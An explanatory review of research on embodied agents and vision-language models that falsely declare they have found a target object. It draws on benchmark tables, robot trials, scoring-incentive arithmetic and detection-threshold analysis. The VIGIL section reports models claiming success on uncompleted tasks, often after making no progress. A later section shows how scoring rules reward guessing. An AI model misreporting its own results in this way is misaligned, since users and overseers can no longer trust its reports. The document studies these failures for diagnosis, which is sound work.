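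The test has 1,000 episodes in computer-generated homes, divided equally among eight kinds of task. In some, the agent only has to click on an object in view, walk up to it, find one that is out of view, or say whether a microwave is open or closed. Others are longer, such as finding an object and switching it on, or taking something from one container and putting it in another. The agent sees only its camera image and gets no signal that an action has worked. If it has not completed the task, it can say so.

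Most models did not. The table shows six of the ten models the paper analyses in detail. The fourth column gives the share of episodes in which the model claimed success, out of those where it had not completed the task.

| Model | Task completed | False claims of success, per 1,000 episodes | Share of uncompleted tasks claimed as successes | False claims made at zero progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
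| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 225 | 53% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 165 | 31% | 75% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 353 | 59% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 49 | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 302 | 43% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 650 | 87% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks, but it claimed success in more than half of those it did not complete. GPT-5.4 completed half as many tasks but claimed success in a smaller share of the ones it did not complete.

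The program tracks progress on a scale from 0 to 1, based on measures such as the distance to the target and the state of the object. The last column shows that, across the ten models, between 65% and 88% of false claims came at zero, when the agent had moved no closer to the target and changed nothing relevant. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may sincerely misjudge the scene, or it may use "success" as a default way to leave the task. Their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

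An agent that rarely reports success will make few false claims, even if its judgment is poor. InternVL3.5-38B made only 49 false claims, largely because it never filed a report in 66.1% of episodes. It completed the task in 399 episodes but kept going without reporting in 201 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 4 of its 577 completed episodes.

Chen and colleagues' standard instructions warn the agent that seeing or approaching an object is not enough to report success. Removing this warning for 20 openly available model configurations changed the share of episodes with both a completed task and a correct report by at most 4.8 points. The researchers also tried telling the agent when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach. This cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports, which include wrong answers about an object's state, by 23 points. The share of tasks it both completed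 and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

These rates are not false-stop rates for object search. Only two of the eight kinds of task ask the agent to find an object that is out of view, and one of those also requires it to do something with the object. In another kind, the object is visible from the start and the agent must come within 1.5 metres of it. A model that reports success from across the room is making a false claim by VIGIL's rules, even though it may be looking at the right object. In ObjectNav, that would be a positioning error. The paper does not count false claims separately for each kind of task. The models also differ from the fourteen that Zhou and colleagues tested, most of which are newer. VIGIL does show that some models report success with almost no evidence, even when they could report failure.

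### Trials on physical robots

All the rates so far come from simulation. The Wu and Zhou groups also used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, but neither measured a false-stop rate on it.

Wu and colleagues tried their checking layer in two real rooms, one with a chair as the candidate and the other with an armchair. Stacked blocks hid the candidate at first, and the system did not decide until the robot had moved around them. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often it would accept the wrong object.

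The trials by Zhou and colleagues are more informative, because they list the outcome of each one. Claude Fable 5 controlled the robot through 31 short tasks in a laboratory and an office. By the paper's own judgments, 21 succeeded, one partly succeeded, eight failed and a camera fault cut one short. Three of the failures involved going to the wrong object:

- Sent to "the chair with a controller on it", the robot went to a different chair.
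- On a longer route, it had to return to the chair it had just walked around and stopped at a similar one.
- After turning around to look for a robot arm on a table, it stopped at a cart with a monitor on it and reported that the cart was the arm.

Only the last is a confuser in the ObjectNav sense, since the other two stops were at the right category of object.

Three in 31 does not estimate how often a robot makes this mistake, because Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks by hand to probe particular abilities, and four runs ended early. The researchers had no independent record of the robot's position, so they judged the outcomes from its images and motion reports. Most tasks also named an object in or near the starting room, so the robot was much less likely to meet a confuser than it would be when searching an unfamiliar building. Several other failures did not involve recognition. In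 one, the robot's rear caught in a doorway that its camera had already cleared. In another, the robot turned about 11 degrees instead of the commanded 90 and went off in the wrong direction.

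## Why agents declare success too readily

An agent looking for a bed may stop at a sofa because it can't tell the two apart. It may also stop too early because its training taught it little about when to stop, because the benchmark rewards a guess more than further searching, or because it acts as if whatever the instruction names must exist. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same stop. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that correct one factor and leave the others unchanged.

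### Replacing the agent's perception with the truth

If an agent stops wrongly because it misjudges what is in view, telling it what is there should remove the wrong stops. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the same small VLM twice on the same expert demonstrations. One copy received camera images and its own past actions. The other also received a short text at every step, drawn from the scene's labels, that listed the objects in view and gave the distance to the goal when the goal was visible. Both copies then ran all 3,000 HM3D-OVON episodes with unfamiliar goal categories.

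| Outcome | Images only | Images and correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 0.25 m of an accepted viewpoint | 2,288 (76%) | 2,818 (94%) |
| Success | 1,569 (52%) | 2,679 (89%) |
| Wrong stop, after coming that close | 183 | 0 |
| Wrong stop, without coming that close | 507 | 0 |
| Timeout, after coming that close | 536 | 139 |
| Timeout, without coming that close | 205 | 182 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gap between reaching the goal (76%) and succeeding (52%). Most of that gap is missed stops, because three quarters of the agents that failed after reaching the goal ran out of steps. False declarations are mainly in the fourth row. Of the 690 wrong stops, 507 came in episodes where the agent had never been near a goal. Those stops also ended the search early, which is probably the main reason the copy with correct text reached the goal so much more often.

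With correct text, the wrong stops disappeared. Better vision alone might not remove them all, because the text nearly specified when to stop. Its shortest distance range was "under 0.15 metres", and the expert that both copies imitated stops within 0.15 metres of its destination. The experiment does show that the policy can search well, and that it stops in the right place when it has reliable information about the goal.

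At test time there are no labels to compile into text, so the system has to predict it. A perception model reads recent images and the goal word, lists up to 16 kinds of object in view and, if it reports seeing the goal, estimates its distance range. A separate policy model reads this text along with the images and chooses the next action. The policy learned from correct text, so Liu and colleagues could replace the predictions with correct text, one part at a time, without retraining.

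On the 2,309 audited episodes with unfamiliar goals, the system succeeded 69.6% of the time with its own predictions. Correcting only the distance when the model had correctly reported the goal raised this to 78.6%. Correcting the list of objects as well raised it to 91.6%, compared with 96.1% for the expert. Wrong stops fell from 509 to 69. The first correction mostly fixes cases where the agent finds the right object but stops too far away. The second, which added 13 points, is the relevant one for false declarations, although it also helps agents that would otherwise have overlooked the goal.

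The causes of the system's 703 failures are consistent with this. Wrong judgements of whether the goal was in view account for 43% and wrong distances for 26%. The 43% combines the 241 false declarations with 62 episodes in which the agent reached a visible goal but failed to report it and timed out, so false declarations caused by perception make up only 34% of all failures. At most 17% of the wrong stops happened without a perception error in the last image. Some of these may be due to the text giving distances too coarsely, since its shortest range in the finished system is "under 0.5 metres" and success requires being within 0.25 metres.

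Modular systems show the same pattern. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, reviewed 1,000 simulated searches by hand and found 120 failures. They attributed 68 to the object detector, most often because it labelled a bed as a sofa, the reverse of the error that Wu and colleagues counted. Those 68 may include targets that the detector missed, so they may not all be false stops. In another 17 failures the agent got trapped in a narrow space, in 15 it ran out of steps before it had explored enough, in 11 it lost the target after changing floors, and in two the map was faulty. In only seven did the agent locate the target and keep exploring instead of stopping.

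Wang and colleagues also changed only the detector in two systems that chose where to go by simple rules. Fine-tuning a general-purpose detector on images from the test's family of scanned buildings raised success from 77.7% to 83.8% in one system and from 71.2% to 79.9% in the other. Changing the type of neural network that chose where to explore changed success by 0.1 points. Five robotics researchers who steered through a sample of the episodes with the same sensor data succeeded 98% of the time, so the images and depth readings usually contained enough information to find the target.

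### What demonstrations teach about stopping

Better recognition would help. A model built on a VLM recognises objects poorly even though the VLM has seen vast numbers of labelled beds and sofas before navigation training. Liu and colleagues blame behaviour cloning, which trains the model to copy an expert's next action. The expert explores in the same way for any goal until the goal comes into view, so practice at searching for chairs also prepares a policy to search for towels. Stopping, however, depends on the particular goal, and each demonstration contains only one stop, always at an object from one of the training categories.

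Their remedy was to make the perception model describe every image, which gives it a training label about the goal at every step instead of one per episode. The labels also cover objects that are never goals in training. If scarce examples of stopping were the main problem, the extra labels should help most with unfamiliar goals, but they helped with both kinds. On the audited episodes, the full system beat a policy without text by 4.9 points on familiar goals and 6.0 points on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them shrank only from 9.1 points to 8.0. With correct text, the gap was 1.2 points. The extra labels improved recognition overall, but new categories remained much harder to recognise than old ones.

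The model's design mattered as well as the number of labels. When a single model wrote the description and then acted on it, success on unfamiliar goals was 50.7%, compared with 63.6% for a policy that wrote no description. The combined model also detected fewer visible goals than the separate perception model. This supports the view that learning to imitate actions can erode a VLM's existing knowledge of objects, or at least its ability to use it.

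The rarity of stops in the training data better explains why agents walk past their targets than why they stop too readily. A policy that sees about 80 images for every stop gets far more practice at moving on, which fits the 536 timeouts near a goal. A gap in the demonstrations may account for false declarations. The standard training episodes all contain the target, so the policy never sees a search that should end with the conclusion that the object isn't there. Every successful demonstration, however long, ends in a stop.

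The expert may add to the confusion. Although it reads the goal's identity from the scene's labels, it ended 63 of the 2,309 audited episodes with a wrong stop. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all its failures to running out of steps or unexplored frontiers, so it probably made most of these stops because it had no frontiers left to explore. If the demonstrations included similar searches, they taught the policy to stop when a search fails as well as when it succeeds. With correct text, the finished system made 51 wrong stops in episodes where it never reached a goal, close to the expert's 63.

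Adding searches for absent objects to the training data does not fix the problem by itself, because the agent may then declare objects missing prematurely. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote route-following instructions so that half of them named an object missing from the room, and gave the agent a NOT-FOUND answer. A policy trained by imitation tended to give that answer too early. Su and colleagues explain that many paths through a room are reasonable, so the demonstrations contain no clear signal that a search is finished. Small mistakes then lead the agent into situations the expert never met, where it becomes unreliable at deciding when to end the episode.

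### Earlier evidence that stopping is a separate skill

Researchers had isolated the effect of the stop decision before VLM policies existed. In *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (2021), Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues tested a modular system that predicts a map of the objects beyond its view. It succeeded on 32.7% of 795 of their harder MP3D episodes. Success rose to 50.8% when they added an oracle, a program with access to the true object positions, which ended the episode as soon as the agent came within the success distance of one metre. Replacing the system's movement controller with perfect paths to the places the system had chosen raised success to 50.4%, and making both changes raised it to 80.5%.

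This kind of oracle corrects missed stops as well as false ones, so the 18-point gain doesn't measure how often the system wrongly declared success. It also credits an agent that passes the target without recognising it, the flaw that led Anderson and colleagues to call for a stop action. The figures do show that poor stopping decisions limited this system about as much as failures to reach the right place did.

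In *Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation*, Song, Nguyen and Lee (2023) used a separate model to help decide when to stop. Their agent, DITA, learned by trial and error in computer-generated rooms, with a reward for success. They also trained a "judge", a classifier that used only moments when the target was visible and learned from the reward whether stopping there was right. The agent stopped outright only when its own probability of stopping and the judge's added up to at least 1.5 out of 2. If the judge's output favoured waiting, the agent had to choose another action. DITA's success rate was 71.4%, compared with 65.3% for the system it was built on. On longer searches, the rates were 57.9% and 50.0%.

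The system received the true list of visible objects from the simulator, so it could hardly mistake a sofa for a bed. The remaining difficulties were judging distance without a depth image and knowing when the search was over. In one example, the older system turned around on the spot and ended the episode before finding the target. With the judge, success fell from 82.4% to 63.2% in bathrooms but rose by more than 25 points in living rooms.

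### Why a guess can be worth more than a search

Because SR treats a false stop no worse than a timeout, an agent has a reason to guess. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. An accepted stop scores 1, and any other ending scores 0.
2. The agent has a candidate that is the target with probability q. Stopping there therefore scores q on average.
3. Searching on scores V on average, where V is the probability that the agent would still end the episode with an accepted stop, at this candidate or another.
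4. The agent chooses whichever option has the higher average score, or its developers train and tune it until it behaves as if it did.

The agent should therefore stop whenever q is greater than V. If it has a 40% chance of succeeding by continuing to search, it should stop at a candidate that is 41% likely to be a bed, even though the claim "I have found the bed" would be false more often than true. As the budget runs out, V falls towards zero, and on the last step the agent should stop at any candidate that might be a bed.

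Now suppose that a false stop costs c points and a timeout still costs nothing. Stopping scores 1 with probability q and −c with probability 1 − q, so the agent should stop when

$$q - (1-q)\,c > V, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{V + c}{1 + c}$$

With V = 0.4, the agent needs q above 0.4 if there is no penalty and above 1.4/2 = 0.7 if c = 1. The table gives the minimum probability for other values.

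| Value of searching on (V) | No penalty | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The bottom row changes most. Without a penalty, an agent with no steps left should accept any candidate. With c = 1, it should declare success only if the candidate is more likely than not to be the target. In practice, a penalty would also lower V, because further searching can also end in a false stop. An agent that would go on to succeed in 40% of cases and stop falsely in 20% has V = 0.4 without a penalty and V = 0.2 with c = 1. Its threshold therefore rises to 0.6, rather than the 0.7 it would reach if V stayed at 0.4.

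This explanation fits late guesses better than early ones. The agent in the sofa example accepted its candidate at step 50 of 500, when V should still be high for a system that succeeds in about 64% of its searches, as VLFM does on HM3D v2. It could also have looked at the sofa again from close up in a few more steps. The wrong stops that Liu and colleagues illustrate for LightNav-0 came at steps 136, 275, 280 and 328 of 500. They chose those episodes as examples, so the timing may not be typical, but none looks like a last-minute guess.

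One reason agents declare success too readily is that V can be low even early in a search. Wu and colleagues added a checking layer to VLFM that prevented some of its false stops and false rejects, but very roughly only one in seven of the rescued searches went on to succeed. If that is the chance of finding the bed after rejecting a doubtful sofa, the scoring rule favours accepting almost anything the detector proposes.

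SPL strengthens the incentive to stop, since it reduces the value of a success after a long search. Suppose the nearest bed is 10 metres from the start and the agent has walked 12 metres when it meets a candidate. If the candidate is the bed, stopping scores 10/12, or 0.83. If searching on gives a 60% chance of success after a total walk of 40 metres, it is worth 0.6 × 10/40 = 0.15. The agent should then stop if q, the probability that the candidate is the bed, is above 0.15/0.83 = 0.18, whereas SR alone would require 0.6. Su and colleagues warn that the usual scores for route-following also encourage agents to stop early, and they designed their own score partly for this reason.

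Training by trial and error can give agents another reason to stop searching, because developers often deduct a small amount from the reward for every step to discourage wandering. If a search is long and unlikely to succeed, the expected deductions can exceed the expected reward, making V negative. The agent then does best to end the episode at once, even if it has found no candidate. Song and colleagues describe this as a trap that agents fall into when they struggle to connect their actions with the distant reward. It would explain why the older system stopped after turning around on the spot.

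The fourth premise is the weakest. VLFM doesn't estimate V, and its threshold stays the same throughout an episode. Scoring can affect it only through its developers, who may choose a low threshold because it gives a better SR. A policy that imitates an expert has no reward to maximise, and the one that Liu and colleagues trained on correct text for their first experiment did not guess. All 321 of its failures were timeouts, although stopping anywhere would have scored no worse. For agents trained by imitation, wrong information about the goal explains false stops much better than a calculated gamble does.

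General-purpose models are the most likely to guess deliberately. In Zhou and colleagues' interface, every movement command returns the number of steps left, so a model can tell when it is about to run out. The hedged messages that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after failed routes are consistent with guessing. But the instructions told the models to stop only beside a visible target. Training on these benchmarks would have exposed the models to the scoring rule, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether the vendors had done this. The VIGIL results also suggest that scoring is not the whole explanation, because models there often claimed success when they could have reported failure. A direct test would run the same agent with and without a penalty for false stops and compare how sure it needs to be before it stops.

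### Assuming that the instruction is right

The remaining explanation is that the agent believes the target is present before it looks. Someone who asks for the bed in the back room implies that the room has a bed, and an agent that accepts this needs less visual evidence to conclude that it has found one.

In an invented example, an agent sees a long, low shape under a blanket that could be a bed or a sofa. Its detector draws a "bed" box around 90% of beds that look like this and 20% of sofas. If the agent is in a bedroom and thinks the shape is 80% likely to be a bed, the box raises its estimate to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.04), or 95%. In a living room, where its estimate starts at 10%, the same box raises it only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. An instruction that mentions "the bed in the living room" could raise that starting estimate from 10% to 80%, and the agent would then reach 95% from the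 same visual evidence.

Trusting instructions is usually sensible. Su and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people misremembered where an object was in about one recall trial in seven, so most instructions based on memory would be right. Standard ObjectNav tests guarantee that the target exists. An agent tuned on them learns to treat the instruction as true, and it will keep doing so in a building where the instruction is false.

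To separate this cause from poor vision, an experiment has to give the agent perfect information about the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 language models. Each model received a household task and a written list of the objects present, and had to translate the task into a formal goal for a robot, such as "the book is on the shelf". The tasks came from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In some cases, the researchers removed an object the task needed. In others, they replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so the right response was to produce no goal.

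The table shows how often the missing objects nevertheless appeared in the output, for six of the models.

| Model | Needed object removed (VirtualHome) | Unrelated scene (VirtualHome) | Unrelated scene (BEHAVIOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 62% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 13% |
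| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 66% | 18% |

The models had the complete list in writing, so visual misdetection cannot explain these errors. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in BEHAVIOR to its simpler tasks, which name the objects to move, whereas a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to infer that it needs a computer and keyboard. Reasoning did not reduce the errors of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model they tested with its reasoning mode both on and off. It named 62% of the missing objects with reasoning on and 47% with it off.

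Some outputs that avoided missing objects were closer to a false stop. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and decided to pick up some clothes instead. Like the agent that settles for a sofa, these models substituted an available object for the missing one. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes refused outright, for example by replying that the list contained no phone.

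The models' expectations about rooms also affected their errors. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine and leave out the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards objects that usually occur together.

They also compared written and visual information by testing three smaller VLMs on tasks that mentioned an extra object absent from the scene. With only an image of the scene, the models included the absent object in 32%, 47% and 37% of cases. With only an accurate written list of the objects present, the rates were 30%, 41% and 33%, so most of the errors remained. Giving the models both the image and the list reduced the rates further, to between 24% and 36%. This is the most direct evidence that trust in the instruction causes errors by itself, but the test was small and counted harmless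 mentions as errors. For example, one task warned the robot not to bump into a printer that didn't exist, and a model that set the goal of not touching the printer was marked wrong.

Correcting the models afterwards helped most when the feedback was specific. In the unrelated VirtualHome scenes, three smaller models had named 66% to 71% of the missing objects. They still named 55% to 61% after general advice to revise their answers, but only 25% to 42% after feedback that listed the objects they had invented.

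HEAL measures planning, and none of its models moved through a building or declared that it had found anything. They are also all older than the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Even so, HEAL's results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose policies made few or no wrong stops once they had correct text. This is probably because those policies had practised with correct text and mostly learned to wait until the goal appeared in it, while the language models in HEAL had no such practice. But the policies never encountered a building without the target, so they may still stop wrongly when the object is absent, even with correct text.

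The goal word may still bias the perception model in the finished system toward reporting the object, because the model receives the word along with the images and was trained on searches in which the goal existed. This bias may explain why it reported a book when there was neither a book nor an apparent look-alike. Running the model on the same images with a different goal word would show how many of its 241 false reports arose this way.

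## What detection thresholds can and cannot fix

If a detector draws a "bed" box around a sofa and gives it a score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 prevents the false stop. Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy for false declarations because it requires no training or extra components, but it also makes the agent miss some real beds. How well it works depends on how much the scores of beds and sofas overlap and on what other objects are in the building.

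### Hit rates, false alarms and precision

Three rates describe what a detector does at a given threshold. For the prompt "bed", they are:

- the hit rate, which is the share of real beds that get a box scoring above the threshold (also called recall);
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other objects that get such a box;
- precision, which is the share of the boxes above the threshold that contain a real bed.

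False declarations lower precision, the share of an agent's stops that are correct. VLFM's precision on HM3D v2 was about 77%.

Suppose we run a detector on 100 beds and 400 other large objects, most of them nothing like a bed and a few of them sofas.

| Threshold | Beds accepted | Other objects accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 80 | 95% | 20% | 54% |
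| 0.5 | 85 | 40 | 85% | 10% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 24 | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 20% | 3% | 63% |

A higher threshold can only remove boxes, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall or stay the same. Precision can rise or fall. Here it rises to 71% and then drops, because raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two thirds of the correct bed detections but only half of the false alarms.

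In a search, a miss is less serious than a false alarm. An agent that misses a bed from the doorway may still detect it from the middle of the room, but declaring success at a sofa ends the episode. This favours a stricter threshold than the one that performs best on single images, but not one so strict that the agent misses beds it has seen from several sides.

### Confusers that outscore the target

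The 12 other objects that pass even the 0.9 threshold in the table are the hardest to remove. Wu and colleagues observe that detectors often draw tight boxes around confusers and give them high confidence, so raising the threshold removes true targets before it removes these errors.

A detector might give a score of 0.85 for "bed" to a sofa in full view and 0.55 to a real bed half hidden by a door frame. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both, 0.6 accepts only the sofa, and 0.9 rejects both. No threshold accepts only the bed, because a threshold can separate real targets from false ones only when the real ones score higher. In this example, the score depends as much on how clearly the camera sees an object as on what the object is.

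Developers can also put the threshold on a second check instead of on the detector. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to answer yes or no about each candidate, then had it withhold its answer whenever the probability of that answer fell below a threshold. They tested it on 5,184 candidates from buildings not seen in training. With the threshold, the VLM withheld its answer on about 81% of the views that were too poor to decide from, whereas without one it had to answer them all. But the share of clear views it answered correctly fell from 87.4% to 79.8% for real targets and from 78.6% to 69.4% for confusers. Low confidence is evidently not a reliable sign of a poor view, since the threshold also withheld many correct answers on clear views.

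### A threshold tuned on one set of buildings

Developers usually pick the detection threshold that works best on a validation set, and it then stays fixed while the robot moves through buildings unlike those in the validation set.

Wu and colleagues tested what this does to their yes-or-no verifier. They chose its threshold once, on HM3D validation scenes, and applied it unchanged to three sets of candidates: new HM3D buildings, MP3D buildings, and rendered hard cases that vary the camera's distance and angle and partly hide the object. They compared it with their full system, CLOSER, whose VLM learned from training examples with poor views to give a third answer, "uncertain". In the table, false stops are a percentage of non-target candidates, false rejects are a percentage of true targets, and "deferred" is the percentage of poor views on which the verifier correctly withheld a decision.

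| Candidates | Verifier | False stops | False rejects | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New HM3D buildings | fixed threshold | 12.6 | 11.2 | 81.4 |
| New HM3D buildings | trained "uncertain" label | 7.5 | 8.4 | 84.6 |
| MP3D buildings | fixed threshold | 17.9 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| MP3D buildings | trained "uncertain" label | 8.6 | 9.3 | 82.1 |
| Rendered hard cases | fixed threshold | 23.4 | 20.7 | 46.8 |
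| Rendered hard cases | trained "uncertain" label | 9.8 | 10.9 | 79.2 |

With the fixed threshold, false stops nearly doubled between the HM3D buildings and the rendered cases, and false rejects rose almost as much. Both rose because, on unfamiliar material, the model gave confident answers about views that didn't justify them. Those answers cleared the threshold, so the verifier withheld judgment on fewer than half of the poor views (last column). A stricter threshold would have caught more of these answers, but finding the right value requires labelled examples from the new buildings, which a deployed robot doesn't have.

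The trained label held up much better. Both verifiers learned from the same images, which included rendered confusers, so familiarity with rendering can't explain the difference. The label may not explain the whole difference, however, because the full system also combines up to four views of each candidate. When Wu and colleagues restricted it to the latest view, its false-stop rate on new HM3D buildings was 11.4%, close to the fixed threshold's 12.6%. The small change in performance across the three sets is clearer evidence of the label's advantage than the gap on familiar data.

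### The same detector in a bedroom and a living room

As with the shape under the blanket, a "bed" box is weaker evidence in a living room than in a bedroom, even if the detector's error rates are the same in both. If π is the chance that the target is present before the detector looks, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that it is present after a detection is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{detection}) = \frac{h\,\pi}{h\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

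Take a detector that gives one verdict per room, with h = 90% and f = 10%.

| Chance of a bed before looking | Rooms with a bed, out of 1,000 | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The detector reports a bed in 90% of rooms that have one and 10% of rooms that don't. In a row of bedrooms, its reports are almost always correct. Among living rooms and offices, where rooms without a bed outnumber rooms with one by nine to one, half its reports are false at the same threshold.

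Raising the bottom row to 90% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.1% if the hit rate stayed the same. If the stricter threshold also cut the hit rate to 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. An agent could instead require more evidence in places where the target is unlikely to be. VLFM's map of promising areas could identify those places, but VLFM uses the map only to choose where to explore.

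The effect is stronger for single images, because most images in a search don't contain the target. If the target is in view in 5% of the images, a detector that reports it in 90% of those and in 5% of the rest is right in fewer than half of its reports.

### How false alarms add up over a search

An agent that searches a whole floor meets more than one object that might fool it. Suppose that it comes across m distinct confusers and accepts each one with probability f. The chance that it gets past all of them is (1 − f) multiplied by itself m times, so the chance of at least one false stop is

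$$P(\text{false stop}) = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

The table applies this to four of the false-stop rates from the shift test, two for the fixed threshold and two for the trained label.

| False-stop rate per candidate (f) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (trained label, HM3D) | 8% | 14% | 27% | 46% |
| 9.8% (trained label, rendered) | 10% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 12.6% (fixed threshold, HM3D) | 13% | 24% | 42% | 66% |
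| 23.4% (fixed threshold, rendered) | 23% | 41% | 66% | 88% |

A verifier that is wrong about one confuser in eight produces a false stop in 42% of searches with four confusers. To keep the chance of a false stop below 5%, the error rate per confuser, f, would have to be about 1.3% with four confusers and 0.6% with eight.

The formula assumes that errors on different confusers are independent, which is often untrue in real homes. If a flat has four identical sofas, a detector that mistakes one for a bed will probably mistake them all, so the true chance of a false stop is closer to f than to the formula's result. The formula also assumes that all confusers are equally deceptive. If one of four confusers fools the agent half the time and the other three never do, the average f is 12.5%, for which the formula gives a 41% chance of a false stop, but the true chance is 50%.

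Four confusers is also a demanding case, since most searches on HM3D v2 probably encounter none. The detector-only rule accepted at least 46% of wrong candidates in every group of confusions, so VLFM's false-stop rate would be far above 19.4% if every search on that benchmark encountered even one confuser before reaching the target. The number of confusers should be higher in larger buildings and for rarer targets, and it is also higher when the target is absent.

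When the target exists, the search usually ends at it, and the agent never meets the remaining confusers. Suppose a building holds one bed and four confusers, and the agent meets the five in random order. If it accepts the bed with probability 90% and each confuser with probability 12.6%, it stops at the bed in 70% of searches, stops at a confuser in 24%, and accepts nothing in 6%. Without the bed, the share of false stops rises from 24% to 42%. If the agent accepts each confuser with probability 7.5% instead, removing the bed raises the share from 15% to 27%.

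When the building has no bed, m also tends to increase, because the agent keeps exploring until something stops it. No declaration can be true, so precision is zero at every threshold. The strictest threshold is best in such a building because there are no hits to lose, but a building with a half-hidden bed needs a looser one. The agent has to pick its threshold without knowing which building it is in. A developer who tunes on standard benchmarks sees only buildings with a bed and will tend to choose a threshold that is too loose for buildings without one.

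### More recall, more false reports

A better perception model can raise hits without raising false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping their navigation policy fixed and swapping the model that identifies objects in view. They tried three general-purpose VLMs that had not been trained on the task. Whenever a model correctly identified the goal, the researchers supplied the true distance to it, so the results mainly reflect whether each model identified objects correctly.

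Goal recall is the share of images showing the goal in which the model reported it. Object F1 covers everything the model listed. It combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. Success is the share of successful episodes among the 2,309 audited HM3D-OVON episodes with unfamiliar goals.

| Perception model | Success | Object F1 | Goal recall | Seconds per step |
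|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4% | 58.6% | 95.9% | 16.6 (9.3 on a faster service) |
| Liu and colleagues' trained model | 78.6% | 71.3% | 77.9% | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 72.9% | 57.8% | 89.7% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 66.0% | 48.6% | 83.2% | 1.0 |

The trained model missed the goal most often, yet it led to more successes than Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-6 Luna. Liu and colleagues attribute this to false positives. The two untrained models found more of the goals but also reported more objects that weren't there, and the policy acted on both kinds of report. A policy that has learned to rely on its text input will stop at a falsely reported towel as readily as at a real one, so higher recall helps only if false positives don't rise with it.

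GPT-6 Astra did better than the trained model even though its F1 was nearly 13 points lower. Its advantage came mostly from small goals, which the trained model often missed. Hangers, bottles and books were among the goals the trained model reported least. Astra almost never missed a visible goal that the agent had already reached, and the extra successes outweighed the losses from its false reports.

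F1 is an imperfect guide to false stops because it counts every object in the list, not just the goal. Wrongly listing a lamp lowers a model's F1 but does no harm in a search for a bed. Some of the "wrong" objects may also be real ones that the annotators left out. These problems may explain why Astra and Luna have almost the same F1 but differ by 8.5 points in success. Speed also limits the use of the strongest model. At 9.3 seconds per step, a search that uses all 500 steps would take about 78 minutes, compared with about eight for the trained model. Even Astra's result was nearly 10 points below what the same policy achieves with fully correct text.

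### Averaging scores over several views

An agent walking through a room takes dozens of images, and each one gives the detector another chance to misidentify an object. If a detector mistook a sofa for a bed in 5% of images, independently each time, ten images would produce at least one "bed" box in 40% of cases. A system that acts on any single image above the threshold has this problem, as does one that remembers each object's highest score.

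*ApexNav* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a modular system that averages the scores instead. Before the search, a language model lists objects that a detector could confuse with the target, such as a couch when the target is a bed, and sets the confidence threshold for the target's category. The threshold varies by category because small objects tend to get low scores even when the detector is right. During the search, the detector looks for the target and everything on the list, and the system stores a running score for each label of each object on its map.

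When a new detection arrives, the system updates the score as follows:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,c + v\,d}{n + v}$$

Here c is the old score, d is the score of the new detection, and n and v are the numbers of depth-image points on the object's surface that each score is based on. A close view of a whole sofa therefore counts more than a glimpse of its arm. If the object is in view and the detector does not report it under a given label, the system updates that label with d = 0, which lowers its score.

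Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a table that the detector takes for a bed. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.5, it might go like this:

| View | Detector's "bed" score | Points in view | Running average | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | none | 200 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | none | 300 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

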